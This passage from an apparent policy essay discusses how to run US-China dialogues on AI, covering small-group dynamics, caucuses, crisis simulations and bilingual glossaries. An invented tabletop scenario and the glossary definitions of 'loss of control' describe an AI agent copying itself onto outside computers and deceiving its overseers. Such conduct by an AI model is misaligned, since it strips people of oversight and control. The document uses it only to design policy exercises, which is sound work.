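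In 1989, Stasser and two colleagues found that such groups brought up, on average, 46% of the facts that everyone already had but only 18% of the facts that a single member had. The gap was larger in groups of six than in groups of three. The researchers told some groups to go through the facts before anyone stated a preference, which is close to Kelman's rule about solutions. These groups discussed more facts, but most of the extra facts were ones everyone already knew. Holding back solutions is therefore not enough to bring out facts that only one member has.

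It helps more if people know who knows what. In an experiment that Stasser and others published in 1995, groups shared more of their hidden information when everyone had heard beforehand which subject each member was expert in. All these studies used students, who had no reason to keep secrets. In a US-Chinese meeting, participants will withhold some information on purpose and leave some out only because nobody asked. For example, a Chinese participant may know which ministry first hears about a fault in a data centre and not realise that the Americans don't know.

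### When one side meets alone

A caucus lets a delegation settle its own quarrels and tell a facilitator things it would not say to the other side. It can also help when one side is too divided to propose anything. Kaufman suggests that the other side then write a generous offer, which facilitators carry between the rooms.

In one-side meetings, people who agree with each other may become more extreme, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. In a study published in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put 63 people in Colorado into groups, each made up only of people from Boulder, a liberal city, or only of people from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups discussed affirmative action, civil unions for same-sex couples and whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the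 conservatives more conservative, and opinion within each group was more uniform.

Psychologists usually give two explanations for this polarisation. In a like-minded group, people hear mostly new arguments for what they already believe, and they want to seem at least as committed as everyone else. Both could easily happen in a delegation preparing to meet a rival. But polarisation isn't inevitable. In the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", a random sample of citizens discusses an issue in small, moderated groups with balanced briefing papers, and these groups do not regularly become more extreme. Although a caucus can't have a random mix of opinions, it can have a moderator and a specific task.

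A caucus may also hide disagreements that would be useful for the other side to see. Kelman sometimes arranged private meetings between one Israeli and one Palestinian, but he saw great advantages in groups because each side could watch the other's members disagree. If a delegation settles every dispute beforehand, the other side sees the single bloc it expected.

Herzig and Chanin (2005), in *Constructive Conversations About the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, describe one-side meetings with the opposite purpose. Their guide is for American Jews who disagree with each other about the conflict. In groups of five to eight, a facilitator asks participants about their doubts and dilemmas as well as their convictions. One longtime activist said that until then he had always felt he had to state an oversimplified position and keep defending it. Herzig and Chanin chose that quotation, so it doesn't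 show how often this happens. Still, asking about doubts would be a good way to open an American or Chinese one-side meeting, because a delegation that has just discussed its doubts should find it harder to unite around a slogan.

### Mixed groups and the way back

In a small mixed group, people have more time to speak and fewer compatriots listening. Opposing views may also move closer together, as Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein reported in 1978 for groups split equally between two opposing camps.

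Trust built in small groups may not carry over to the plenary. In Leonard Doob's workshop on the Horn of Africa, the 18 participants came to understand one another's motives much better in small groups, but according to Winkler, this trust did not extend to the whole group. She thinks that a failed joint session may even harden people's positions. When the organisers interviewed 13 of the participants a year later, most were still in touch, but they had not passed on the benefits at home.

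In one of Kaufman's exercises, each side first spends twenty minutes in a separate room, listing at least five major concessions it could live with and the minimum it expects from the other side. Both sides then post their lists in the plenary. The lists may overlap but usually don't. Everyone then joins one of two mixed teams, and each team has twenty minutes to work out an accommodation from the same lists. Kaufman expects the mixed teams to do better because their members want to come back with a result.

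He gives no success rate, and wanting a result can also lead people to accept a vague one. But using two teams has an advantage he doesn't mention. If both come back with much the same idea, the plenary has a reason to take it seriously without having to trust what happened in either room.

### What AI dialogues do

Organisers of AI dialogues publish little about how they divide their days. The Chinese experts in the Brookings-CISS dialogue meet among themselves between rounds, which makes re-entry easier. The Colorado results suggest that such meetings could also harden the members' opinions, especially if they mostly agree.

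At the Venice meeting of IDAIS, the organisers split people by profession, not by country, and the policy experts joined the scientists only for the second half. Like Kelman's order, this keeps people who know the political constraints from discouraging ideas before the scientists have had them. But the policy experts also know things the scientists don't, such as which promises a government could keep, and they arrived after much of the work on the text was done.

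### A timetable for two and a half days

Most of Kelman's one-time workshops left the subject fairly open, but some had a single theme. In 2002, for example, Israeli and Palestinian journalists discussed how the media worsen or calm the conflict. The timetable below also has a single theme, which is what Washington and Beijing should tell each other in the first day after an AI agent from one country breaks into networks in the other. It assumes twelve participants from each side and interpretation after each speaker. It is an illustration that nobody has tried.

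| Time | Who meets | What they do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day before, half a day | Each side alone, with a facilitator | Discuss their doubts and agree on what they can't talk about | Secrets and quarrels come up before the other side is there |
| Day 1, 9:00–10:30 | Plenary | Go over the rules, then each person spends a minute on what he or she knows about | Everyone learns whom to ask |
| 11:00–12:30 | Mixed groups of six | Trace how news of the break-in would reach each country's leaders | Facts that only one person knows take time to come out |
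| 14:00–17:30, with a break | Two mixed groups of twelve | Discuss one side's needs and fears, then the other's | Twelve was the most that Kelman usually had |
| Day 2, 9:00–9:30 | Plenary | Compare the two groups' lists of fears | Everyone looks for solutions to the same problem |
| 9:30–11:00 | Mixed groups of six | Write ideas alone for ten minutes, then draft a first message between the governments | All four groups have the same task, so they can compare results |
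| 11:30–12:30 | Plenary | One American and one Chinese participant present each draft, and others only ask questions | Neither side can treat a draft as the other's idea |
| 14:00–15:00 | Each side alone | Work out what its government would refuse, and why | People have actual drafts to discuss, and an hour leaves little time to harden |
| 15:15–16:45 | Mixed groups of six | Explain the obstacles and look for ways round them | Each side learns what limits the other |
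| Day 3, 9:00–10:30 | Plenary | Agree on a short record of options and disagreements, without names | Everyone has to accept the same words |
| 11:00–12:30 | Plenary | Plan who will tell whom at home | Kelman's last step can't fall off the end |

Under this plan, each person could speak for about 30 minutes in the small groups, compared with about nine minutes if the participants spent the same hours in plenary. Each group of six could combine three people from each side, with each trio staying together and joining a different trio from the other side each time. After three sessions, everyone would have worked with nine of the twelve people from the other country, with only two compatriots listening.

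On the second afternoon the two sides discuss their constraints separately, whereas Kelman's participants discussed them together. Americans may be franker with each other about which senators would object, and the Chinese delegation may need to agree on how much it can say about its own ministries. Each side may come back with a united refusal, so the facilitator should ask each for its reasons and any internal disagreements rather than a verdict.

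If a late flight shortened the workshop by half a day, it would be better to cut the session on how news travels than the last morning, and to have participants send that information in writing beforehand. With more time, organisers could replace that session with a simulation, in which players would find the same gaps by having to act.

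## What do crisis simulations and role-play games add?

A simulation makes participants work out details that they can skip in a discussion. A retired official who says that his government would notify the other side after an accident has to write the message, decide who sends it and choose what it admits, usually before he knows what happened. Players sometimes discover that a step everyone had taken for granted doesn't exist. But a simulation takes up at least half a day of a short workshop, and it is hard to know how much the players' decisions reveal about how real governments would act.

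### How organisers build an exercise

The tabletop exercise suits a workshop because it fits into an afternoon. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) places it between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a short prompt and explaining their reasons. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year or longer to plan.

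Organisers start by choosing a purpose. They may want to learn how experts think a problem works, compare decisions under different conditions, find new options, judge players against a standard, or teach. Others test a proposal, as the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) did with confidence-building measures for uncrewed vehicles in a hypothetical crisis. Combining these purposes causes trouble, because an organiser with a lesson to teach has to steer the players towards it and then can't claim to have learned what they would have done by themselves.

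The scenario describes the opening situation, including who knows what. Both delegations should check it before the game. If the story begins with a reckless Chinese general, the Chinese players are likely to spend the early part of the game objecting to him.

Each player then gets a role with a job, such as advising a president or running a laboratory. Small teams give everyone something to decide. During the exercise, the organisers hand out new pieces of information, called injects. A good inject forces a decision. Players told that a power station has failed may only discuss it, unless they also learn that the minister is due on television in twenty minutes and have to act.

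Someone must also decide the results of the players' moves. In a simple exercise the facilitator can do this alone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend separate adjudicators, whom military gamers call a "white cell", when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Adversaries have good reason to doubt it. A Chinese team, for example, might suspect bias if an American ruled that its missile had missed. Using two adjudicators, one from each side, or a single adjudicator from a third country would largely avoid this problem.

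In the debrief, players leave their roles and reconstruct what happened. Each team learns what the other knew and how it understood the messages it received. The debrief is the part of an exercise closest to Kelman's joint analysis, so organisers who run late should cut the last inject and keep the debrief.

### Whose part should people play?

Players who represent their own country know how its government works. A former Pentagon official can say which office would hear about an accident first, and a Chinese scientist may know that a provincial government would hear before Beijing did. But they know that their colleagues and rivals are watching. A retired general who backs down in the exercise may worry that the other side will remember it, and a Chinese participant who plays Beijing's response accurately may reveal something secret.

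Playing the other side makes people act on that side's fears, and there is evidence that acting out a conflict predicts decisions better than thinking about it. In 2002 the New Zealand researcher Kesten Green compared ways of predicting the parties' decisions in six real conflicts. People who read a description and used their own judgment chose the right outcome 28% of the time, and game theorists 37%. When people played out the conflict in the parties' roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Green and J. Scott Armstrong later asked people to think carefully about each party's role without acting it out, and their predictions were little better than guessing.

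Green's conflicts included a pay dispute, and most of his players were students, so his percentages may not apply to a nuclear crisis. People can also play an adversary badly; Kaufman's participants usually argued the other side's case in its most extreme form. In a workshop, though, the real adversary is in the next room and can point out such mistakes.

When a game uses invented countries, players don't have to defend their own country or disclose its procedures. But the game has less detail, because an invented country has no ministries, old grudges or territorial claims unless the organisers supply them. Invented countries therefore suit questions about the logic of a situation, such as whether anyone can prove that an incident was an accident.

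### Green-Land and Blue-Land

The former senior official who recalled the "75% safety level" remark also described an exercise from the unofficial talks on military AI that DefenseScoop reported on in 2024. He said the Chinese participants liked to start from broad principles. The Americans brought case studies and simulated scenarios because they wanted to show that principles alone would not help the two militaries in a real situation.

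In one role-play between two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, a weapon from one country hits a plane from the other and kills the pilot. The country that fired the weapon has to show that it did not mean to kill anyone and that the algorithm made a mistake.

The participants soon recognised that nobody would believe this when relations were as tense as those between the United States and China. The country that fired could prove its case only if it had already done an enormous amount of work on safety standards and on openness about how it prepared its systems.

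Suppose Blue-Land's leaders initially think there is a 30% chance that an incident was an accident. Green-Land would always claim an accident after a real one, but suppose it would also claim one after nine in ten deliberate attacks. Its claim should then raise Blue-Land's estimate only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32%. Suppose instead that Green-Land had shared test records before the incident, and they show the same failure. If such records would exist for half of all accidents but only one in twenty attacks, the chance of an accident rises from 30% to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.035), or about 81%. Blue-Land would want to see the records before an incident, since an attacker could forge them afterwards.

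Past incidents partly support the players. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States blamed an outdated map, and China rejected the explanation. But when an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022, Pakistan protested without retaliating. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan did not have to believe every detail of India's explanation to decide against firing back. The Green-Land players considered whether the other side would believe them, but they might have learned more by also considering what it would do while it was still unsure.

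The former official said the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised they would have to go into more detail. The group worked on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct, then on how to test and evaluate military AI, including what should happen after an accident. The Americans meant to finalise proposed standards in Thailand in May 2024.

That December an international group of experts, including Americans and Chinese, completed a paper after nearly two years of discussion and revision. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper's 22 recommended practices, several of which would help a real country in Green-Land's position. Developers should test systems in conditions as close as possible to actual use and identify possible catastrophic errors. States should publish parts of their testing processes. Governments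 should consider standards for investigating and remedying "high consequence incidents".

The conveners were probably CNAS and INHR, a non-profit in Geneva. They run a dialogue between American, Chinese and international experts on the safety of military AI. The dialogue convened a working group on AI and biotechnology in Thailand in May 2024, according to its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, and DefenseScoop's source said that his group would turn to that subject next. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who spoke to DefenseScoop about the same talks, is an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026). The exercise may be older. Shanahan joined around 2020, when the group was drafting its code of conduct. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue was then holding the two-year consultation that led to its own draft code, so it could have hosted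 the exercise.

The only source for the claim that the exercise changed Chinese minds is an anonymous American, who credits his own side. He also says the exercise was partly meant to prove a point, so the Americans had a good idea of the answer before they started. The Chinese participants may have moved to testing for their own reasons, since armies don't want weapons that misfire. None of them seems to have published an account of Green-Land.

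Chinese institutions do write about other exercises. According to CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, Tom Stefanick of Brookings chaired a simulation about AI in military command and decision-making at the twelfth round of the Brookings-CISS dialogue. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue also held four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, which moved from listing risks to analysing scenarios. CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one scenario in which a military AI system misidentifies civilian ships. The experts noticed that agencies and countries had no standard procedure for contacting each other after such an incident. A discussion of principles could easily have missed this gap, which has nothing to do with algorithms.

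### Games about nuclear war

American researchers played crisis games about the Soviet Union long before anyone played them about AI. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier developed political games in the mid-1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked at the State Department, began running exercises with officials and scholars in 1958. American teams played each government, and a control team invented events and decided the results of the teams' moves.

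Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, ran a game on Berlin at Camp David in September 1961, a few weeks after East Germany began building the Wall. He was struck by how the players kept finding ways to avoid war, even though the control team pushed them towards it. In 2018, the political scientist Reid Pauly went through the records of American games played between 1958 and 1972 and similarly found that players from the strategic elite were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

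Yet in 1983 Schelling also helped to design Proud Prophet, in which senior American officials fought a simulated war with the Soviet Union. Paul Bracken of Yale wrote in 2012 that the players followed actual American war plans and that the game ended in a nuclear exchange with about half a billion dead. The difference may be that the Berlin players could improvise while those in Proud Prophet were carrying out existing plans, but it is hard to be sure with one game of each kind.

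Officials can also ignore a game that turns out to be right. In September 1964 the Pentagon ran a game on Vietnam called Sigma II, whose players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser. In the game, American bombing failed to make the North Vietnamese team give in. The United States started its long bombing campaign the following spring, and it also failed to make Hanoi give in.

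The Americans who played Soviet or North Vietnamese leaders could only guess how those leaders thought, but in some simulations Indians and Pakistanis have played their own countries' parts. The US Naval Postgraduate School in California ran one in 2013 with retired officers and other experts from both countries, and later held a second. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier who taught at the school, wrote the report on the first with Ryan French. They concluded that a limited war in South Asia would escalate rapidly into a full war, with a high risk of nuclear use.

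People who had served in the two armies reached this result, so it deserves more attention than the same result from a game between American professors would. Still, a Pakistani officer has a reason to persuade Indians that a limited war can't stay limited, because that belief is part of what deters India from starting one. His moves in the game may have been a sincere forecast, a warning or both.

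### Racing for AI in 43 games

Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, began as a free-form role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge. Players divide into four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies, and try to develop AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides where to put its research effort without knowing the others' choices, and it can keep some of its moves secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once. Near the end, a roll of the dice decides whether a team's most advanced system is safe.

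Three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to twelve players from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and other groups. In at least 39 games, some players had expert knowledge or were training to work in the field. In most games, teams spied on each other and behaved worse in secret than in public. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it themselves. Teams usually formed national blocs, and a government that was losing the AI race often used force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Agreements negotiated in the last minutes seldom held. The games went better when governments coordinated early and when everyone stopped to check their systems before the final step.

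The facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They also became less troubled by the idea of China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected Western countries' autonomy, because players in the Chinese government's role tended to take safety seriously. But those players were mostly Americans and Europeans. None of the in-person games took place in China, and the facilitators noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even American players found it hard to switch from a Democratic president to a Republican one. The games are therefore evidence of how Westerners interested in AI risk imagine Beijing. Workshop organizers could learn more by having Chinese experts watch Americans play China and then asking the experts what the players got wrong.

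Intelligence Rising is also an example of a designer's assumption being reported as a finding. Its designers wrote the rules so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. In most games governments fell behind, and the facilitators list this among their main lessons for policymakers. The lesson may well be true, but the game can't confirm it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. Three of the four researchers are facilitators who helped create the game, and they had written notes for only 17 of the 43 games.

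### How much can a game prove?

In 1964 Robert Levine, an economist at RAND, criticised crisis games in an internal paper, which RAND published in 1991 with replies from Schelling and William Jones. He thought players tended to treat a vivid experience as knowledge. A game follows one invented path through a crisis, but someone who has played it for three days may remember it as though it had happened. Levine thought ordinary study would often be a better use of the time.

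Schelling valued games because a person can't list the things that would never occur to him, however careful his analysis, whereas an opposing team will soon do one of them. He didn't defend games as proof, and on this view people should check the ideas a game produces by other means. Green-Land meets this standard because its players took away an argument about evidence, and anyone can check that argument without having been in the room.

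The argument for games is weaker when organisers draw conclusions from how they ended. Few workshops will play the same crisis even five times, and five games without a war are too few to show that war is unlikely. If 45% of such games ended in war, five in a row would still end peacefully about one time in twenty (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

Some researchers therefore run short games many times and change one detail at random. Erik Lin-Greenberg did this with national security professionals and reported in 2022 that they responded less severely when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a piloted aircraft. The result suggests that the dead pilot in Green-Land mattered as much as the algorithm. It doesn't show that presidents would behave the same way, since players don't have to live with the consequences of their mistakes.

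Even when a game is repeated, people who represent their own country in front of rivals may play tough, as the students in the Carnevale experiment did when the person they bargained for was watching, or they may show restraint that their governments would not. Mixed teams, invented countries, and written moves that don't identify who proposed them reduce this pressure.

An exercise might also make participants more hostile. Someone who has spent an afternoon working out how to deceive the other delegation may become more suspicious of it. The Intelligence Rising facilitators grew more afraid of war, which shows that repeated play can make a person more pessimistic, though their fear may be reasonable. Organisers can lower the risk by including outcomes in which both teams lose and by leaving plenty of time to talk afterwards.

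Melanie Sisson of Brookings raises a different reservation in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. She offers a simplified model of how an AI crisis unfolds, partly to discourage participants from describing real or imagined events, so that they discuss the concepts and values behind their decisions. Sun Chenghao, replying to her, warns that simulations can't cover every plausible future, but he still wants the two countries to hold joint ones to increase transparency and reduce suspicion. The former official in DefenseScoop had the opposite problem, because his group talked about principles too easily. Sisson's model could help a group that keeps arguing about unlikely details, but a group that agrees on everything probably needs a specific incident to respond to, such as a pilot's death.

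### A scenario for scientists

The following exercise is invented, and nobody has tried it. It is for twelve AI scientists, six American and six Chinese, and takes three hours, including an hour for the debrief. Each team has three people from each country, so nobody has to defend a government, and everyone can ask a colleague how the other country's system works. The two countries in the exercise, Arden and Belmar, are fictional, as is the AI system.

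In the scenario, a company in Arden runs AI agents that do research on their own. One morning its engineers find that an agent has copied itself, without being told to, onto rented computers outside the company, some of them in Belmar. Players on the Arden team take roles including the company's chief scientist, the head of the national AI testing institute and the president's adviser. The Belmar team includes a hospital director and an intelligence officer.

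Two co-chairs and a scientist from a third country act as adjudicators. They write down beforehand what the agent will do, and both delegations' chairs approve it, so that no one can accuse the adjudicators of changing the story to favour a team.

| Time | What Arden learns | What Belmar learns | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | The company can't tell how many copies exist. Stopping the known ones may destroy the evidence of how they escaped. | Computers at a large hospital are slowing down, and the traffic comes from Arden. | Whether to contact the other country, and through whom |
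| 0:45 | Belmar's foreign ministry isn't answering the phone. | A newspaper reports an attack by Arden. The president will speak in half an hour. | What to say in public, and what evidence to offer or demand |
| 1:15 | Most copies have stopped. A laboratory in Belmar has captured one and is studying it. | The laboratory says that the copy would save it a year of research. | Whether Belmar should delete the copy, and what Arden will offer in return |

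The unanswered telephone is realistic, since Beijing declined a call from the US defense secretary in February 2023 after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), a China-US Focus commentary, questions whether an AI hotline would be worth much, given the problems with earlier crisis channels. The third inject brings back the race between the two countries, because scientists could otherwise spend the whole session on the dangers of runaway agents, on which they agree.

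With 24 scientists, organisers could run the exercise in two rooms at once and change one detail. In only one of the rooms, Arden and Belmar would have exchanged descriptions of their safety tests a year earlier. Two games can't show that the exchange makes a difference, but the players could compare what each Belmar team was willing to believe.

The debrief starts inside the story and then moves to the real countries:

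- What did you think the other team was doing at each point, and what was it actually doing?
- When did Arden know enough to warn Belmar, and why did it wait?
- What evidence would have convinced Belmar, and could Arden have handed it over without giving away how its system worked?
- Who in Washington or Beijing would have received the first report, and would a scientist have been in the room?
- What would the two governments have needed to set up a year earlier?
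- Which part of the scenario seemed false to you?
- At what point, if any, would you have called this a loss of control?

On the fifth question, players could start from the proposal in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* for a permanent channel with regular meetings and a narrow remit. The proposal draws on the two countries' experience with a similar arrangement for encounters between their armed forces at sea. The sixth question lets players challenge the designers' assumptions before accepting them as lessons. The last may take longest, because American and Chinese experts don't define loss of control in the same way.

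## What are bilingual glossaries for, and what have they shown?

In January 2026, American and Chinese experts published separate definitions of "loss of control", which they added to a parallel glossary. In this kind of glossary, each side writes its own definition of a term so that readers can see the differences. Rivals can also write a shared glossary, with one definition per term that both sides accept. Nuclear experts did this years before anyone compiled a US-Chinese list of AI terms.

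### One definition for both sides

The *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) covers about 1,000 terms. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, produced it with a group of Chinese arms-control scientists. The two groups had been meeting for twenty years by then.

Some of these terms had a history of misunderstanding. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) mentions "deterrence" and "active defense" among those that needed a precise meaning. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, so a Chinese reader could take an American promise to deter China as a promise to bully it. The glossary also has an entry for "assassin's mace", a literal translation of *shashoujian*. Some American analysts had thought the phrase referred to a secret class of weapons,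 but Chinese speakers use it for any trump card, including in sport and business.

Governments then wrote a glossary of their own. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, known as the P5: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. They set up a working group in 2011, and China coordinated the work from 2012 to 2015, according to the foreword to their second edition (P5, 2022). They presented the first edition at the treaty's review conference in 2015. The National Academies credit the scientists' glossary with leading to the P5 glossary, though they helped write the scientists' version themselves. If they are right, this is an unusually clear case of transfer. China's part in both glossaries makes the link plausible.

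The governments' glossary concentrates on technical vocabulary, such as the terms for testing, monitoring and producing nuclear material, according to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016). Governments have less to argue about with many of these terms because they have physical definitions, such as uranium enriched to 90%, whereas the meaning of "deterrence" depends on what each government thinks it is doing.

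### Two lists side by side

The nuclear glossary encouraged the Brookings and Tsinghua teams to attempt one for AI. At the Brookings event in January 2025, Xiao Qian said that the five powers had reached consensus on very sensitive terms after ten years of difficult discussions, and she saw no reason why China and the United States could not do the same. (She was counting up to the second edition. The first took about four years.)

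By February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). In Munich in February 2024 they discussed the first six terms: three kinds of system (weapons, unmanned and autonomous weapons systems), lethality, human-machine interaction, and autonomy and automation, which they treated as one term. The American team explained in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that the teams compared definitions their own governments' agencies had already published, rather than looking for a "lowest common denominator".

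Both teams published their lists on 30 August 2024. The American experts' list, on the Brookings website (2024), relies heavily on Pentagon documents. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has 26 entries, which draw on the Chinese army's dictionary of military terms, national technical standards and a paper that China submitted to the United Nations. The 14 people who compiled it included two professors from a military university and two retired senior colonels. The list is unofficial but probably close to how Chinese officers use these words.

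The teams turned to risk in February 2025, again in Munich. CISS reported that Xiao co-chaired the session with Tucker Hamilton, a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms, and each side then defined nine of them.

One of the American definitions shows why it helps to have a rival read them. The Americans define catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Twenty percent is about 68 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. A disaster that permanently harmed 100 million people would be catastrophic in the United States, but in China only if it also made at least half the country's infrastructure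 or livable environment unusable. A Chinese participant would probably notice this sooner than an American.

On 20 January 2026, both sides published their texts on loss of control. Three weeks later the term was on the agenda again in Munich, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Three terms compared

The table gives shortened versions of both sides' texts.

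| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is able to override it | No single definition. They quote their government's proposal to ban "unacceptable" weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, has no human involvement during the whole mission, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that humans cannot predict |
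| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have proper training on a weapon designed and tested for effective control | Humans confirm the decision at critical points, such as when verifying a target and before a strike |
| Loss of control | Humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | An AI system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

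Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield and attacks any radar it detects, but its crew can call it back. The American definition covers this drone, but China's unacceptable class doesn't, because a weapon must have all five features to belong there and the crew can stop this one. If a Chinese participant offered to support a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American might think he was offering to give up such drones.

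The ban would restrict China very little, because no sensible army wants a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that its own troops can't switch off. The two Chinese classes also leave a gap. A weapon that nobody can stop but that never learns fits neither class. It isn't unacceptable, because it lacks one of the five features, and it isn't acceptable, because humans must be able to intervene in an acceptable weapon at any time. A facilitator could ask the Chinese participants how they would classify it.

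Neither side's standard for meaningful human control is stricter in every case. A soldier who approves every strike within two seconds, using a screen he can't interpret, seems to satisfy the Chinese text but not the American one. A commander who knows an area well and sends in a missile that picks its target an hour later might satisfy the American text but would fail the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the strike.

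The phrase isn't official on either side. The Chinese experts note that it is "not an official military term", and the Americans took their definition from a primer by two scholars, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Pentagon's own rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese edition, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), translates "meaningful" as *youmudide*, or "purposeful". The soldier with the screen is acting purposefully, so the translation may explain part of the difference. Scott Bessent reported that Trump and Xi want humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but this is consistent with both texts, since the soldier and the commander are both involved.

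The Chinese definition of loss of control is broader. If a hospital's scheduling system pursued the wrong goal and the staff turned it off at once, this would be loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the system had failed to follow the objectives humans intended. The Americans would say that the staff had been in control throughout.

Li Qiang, who directs an institute of military law in Beijing, wrote the Chinese text in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He also counts losing control of dangerous knowledge as a kind of loss of control. He takes this from China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Americans would usually call this misuse, since a chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent might be doing exactly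 what its user asked. The two governments could therefore promise to cooperate against loss of control while the Americans were thinking of machines that resist their operators and the Chinese partly of terrorists.

Li also borrows two tests that international courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for what an armed group did. A state has "overall control" of a group if it helps to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as paying, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests.

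The two tests can give opposite answers. The AI agent from the invented country of Arden copied itself onto rented computers without being told to. The company that built the agent and gave it its work arguably still had overall control, but it lost effective control with the first copy because nobody had ordered the copying. Under the American definition, the answer depends on whether the engineers could still direct or oversee the agent, which they probably couldn't once they were unable to count the copies.

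The legal tests also affect who is blamed. A state that lacks the required control over an armed group is usually not responsible for the group's acts, although it may be at fault for failing to prevent them. If the same held for AI, a government could use loss of control as an excuse after an accident. Li may not want that conclusion, since he offers the tests only for reference and the Chinese list of 2024 makes humans ultimately responsible. The Americans should ask him before they accept the comparison.

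### A word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) may cause the most confusion, but neither 2024 list has an entry for it. It covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which usually means protection from attackers. Chinese speakers can add other words to make clear which they mean, but the meaning often depends on context.

The two editions of the Chinese list show how much depends on the translator. The Chinese edition uses *anquan* to describe how people should use an acceptable weapon, what regulation should ensure about weapons in general, and one of the concerns in developing an AI system. The English edition translates these as "safely", "secure" and "security". Elsewhere it translates a phrase about keeping society safe as "ensuring social security", which an American will probably take to mean pensions.

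An interpreter in a meeting has only a second or two to choose a translation. If a Chinese participant proposes cooperation on AI *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", he may want to prevent accidents, keep out hackers or protect the state from hostile content. An American who hears "AI security" may think of export controls and become guarded, while one who hears "AI safety" may agree to something he hasn't understood. The facilitator could ask interpreters to leave the word in Chinese whenever they are unsure, so that someone asks which danger the speaker means.

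The term "loss of control" has a similar problem in English. The Chinese word is *shikong*, which the bilingual version of a Chinese defence ministry statement in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* translates as "technological runaway". Someone reading only the English would not know that the ministry and Li were using the same word. Li's own English text mistakenly warns of what terrorists might do "without insufficient management", which reverses the Chinese meaning. Even experts writing to prevent misunderstandings need someone from the other side to check the translation.

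### What the work achieves

Writing definitions down reveals misunderstandings that people can miss for years in conversation. Jack Shanahan, the retired general in the other series of talks on military AI, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons. They grasped the difference only when both put their definitions in print. He added that the Americans might say "system" where the Chinese used a word that translates as "platform".

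A glossary can also keep a group working when politics makes other talks difficult. Dong Ting, who joined the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue through its terminology group in 2023, said at the Brookings event that substantive talks had become increasingly difficult at one point, but work on terms still gave the two sides "conceptual meeting points". Parallel lists are especially easy to defend at home, because nobody has to accept the other side's wording. A Chinese professor can show his superiors a text drawn largely from Chinese official sources, and an American can do much the same with Pentagon sources. Parallel lists also fit Kelman's rule that participants don't have to agree on anything.

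The lists can also show people where they really disagree. An American who thought China's position on autonomous weapons was evasive, or the same as his own, might learn from comparing the texts which weapons that position leaves out. Dong thinks that asking why the definitions differ is as important as agreeing on them, because each side's technological tradition and sense of danger shape its terms.

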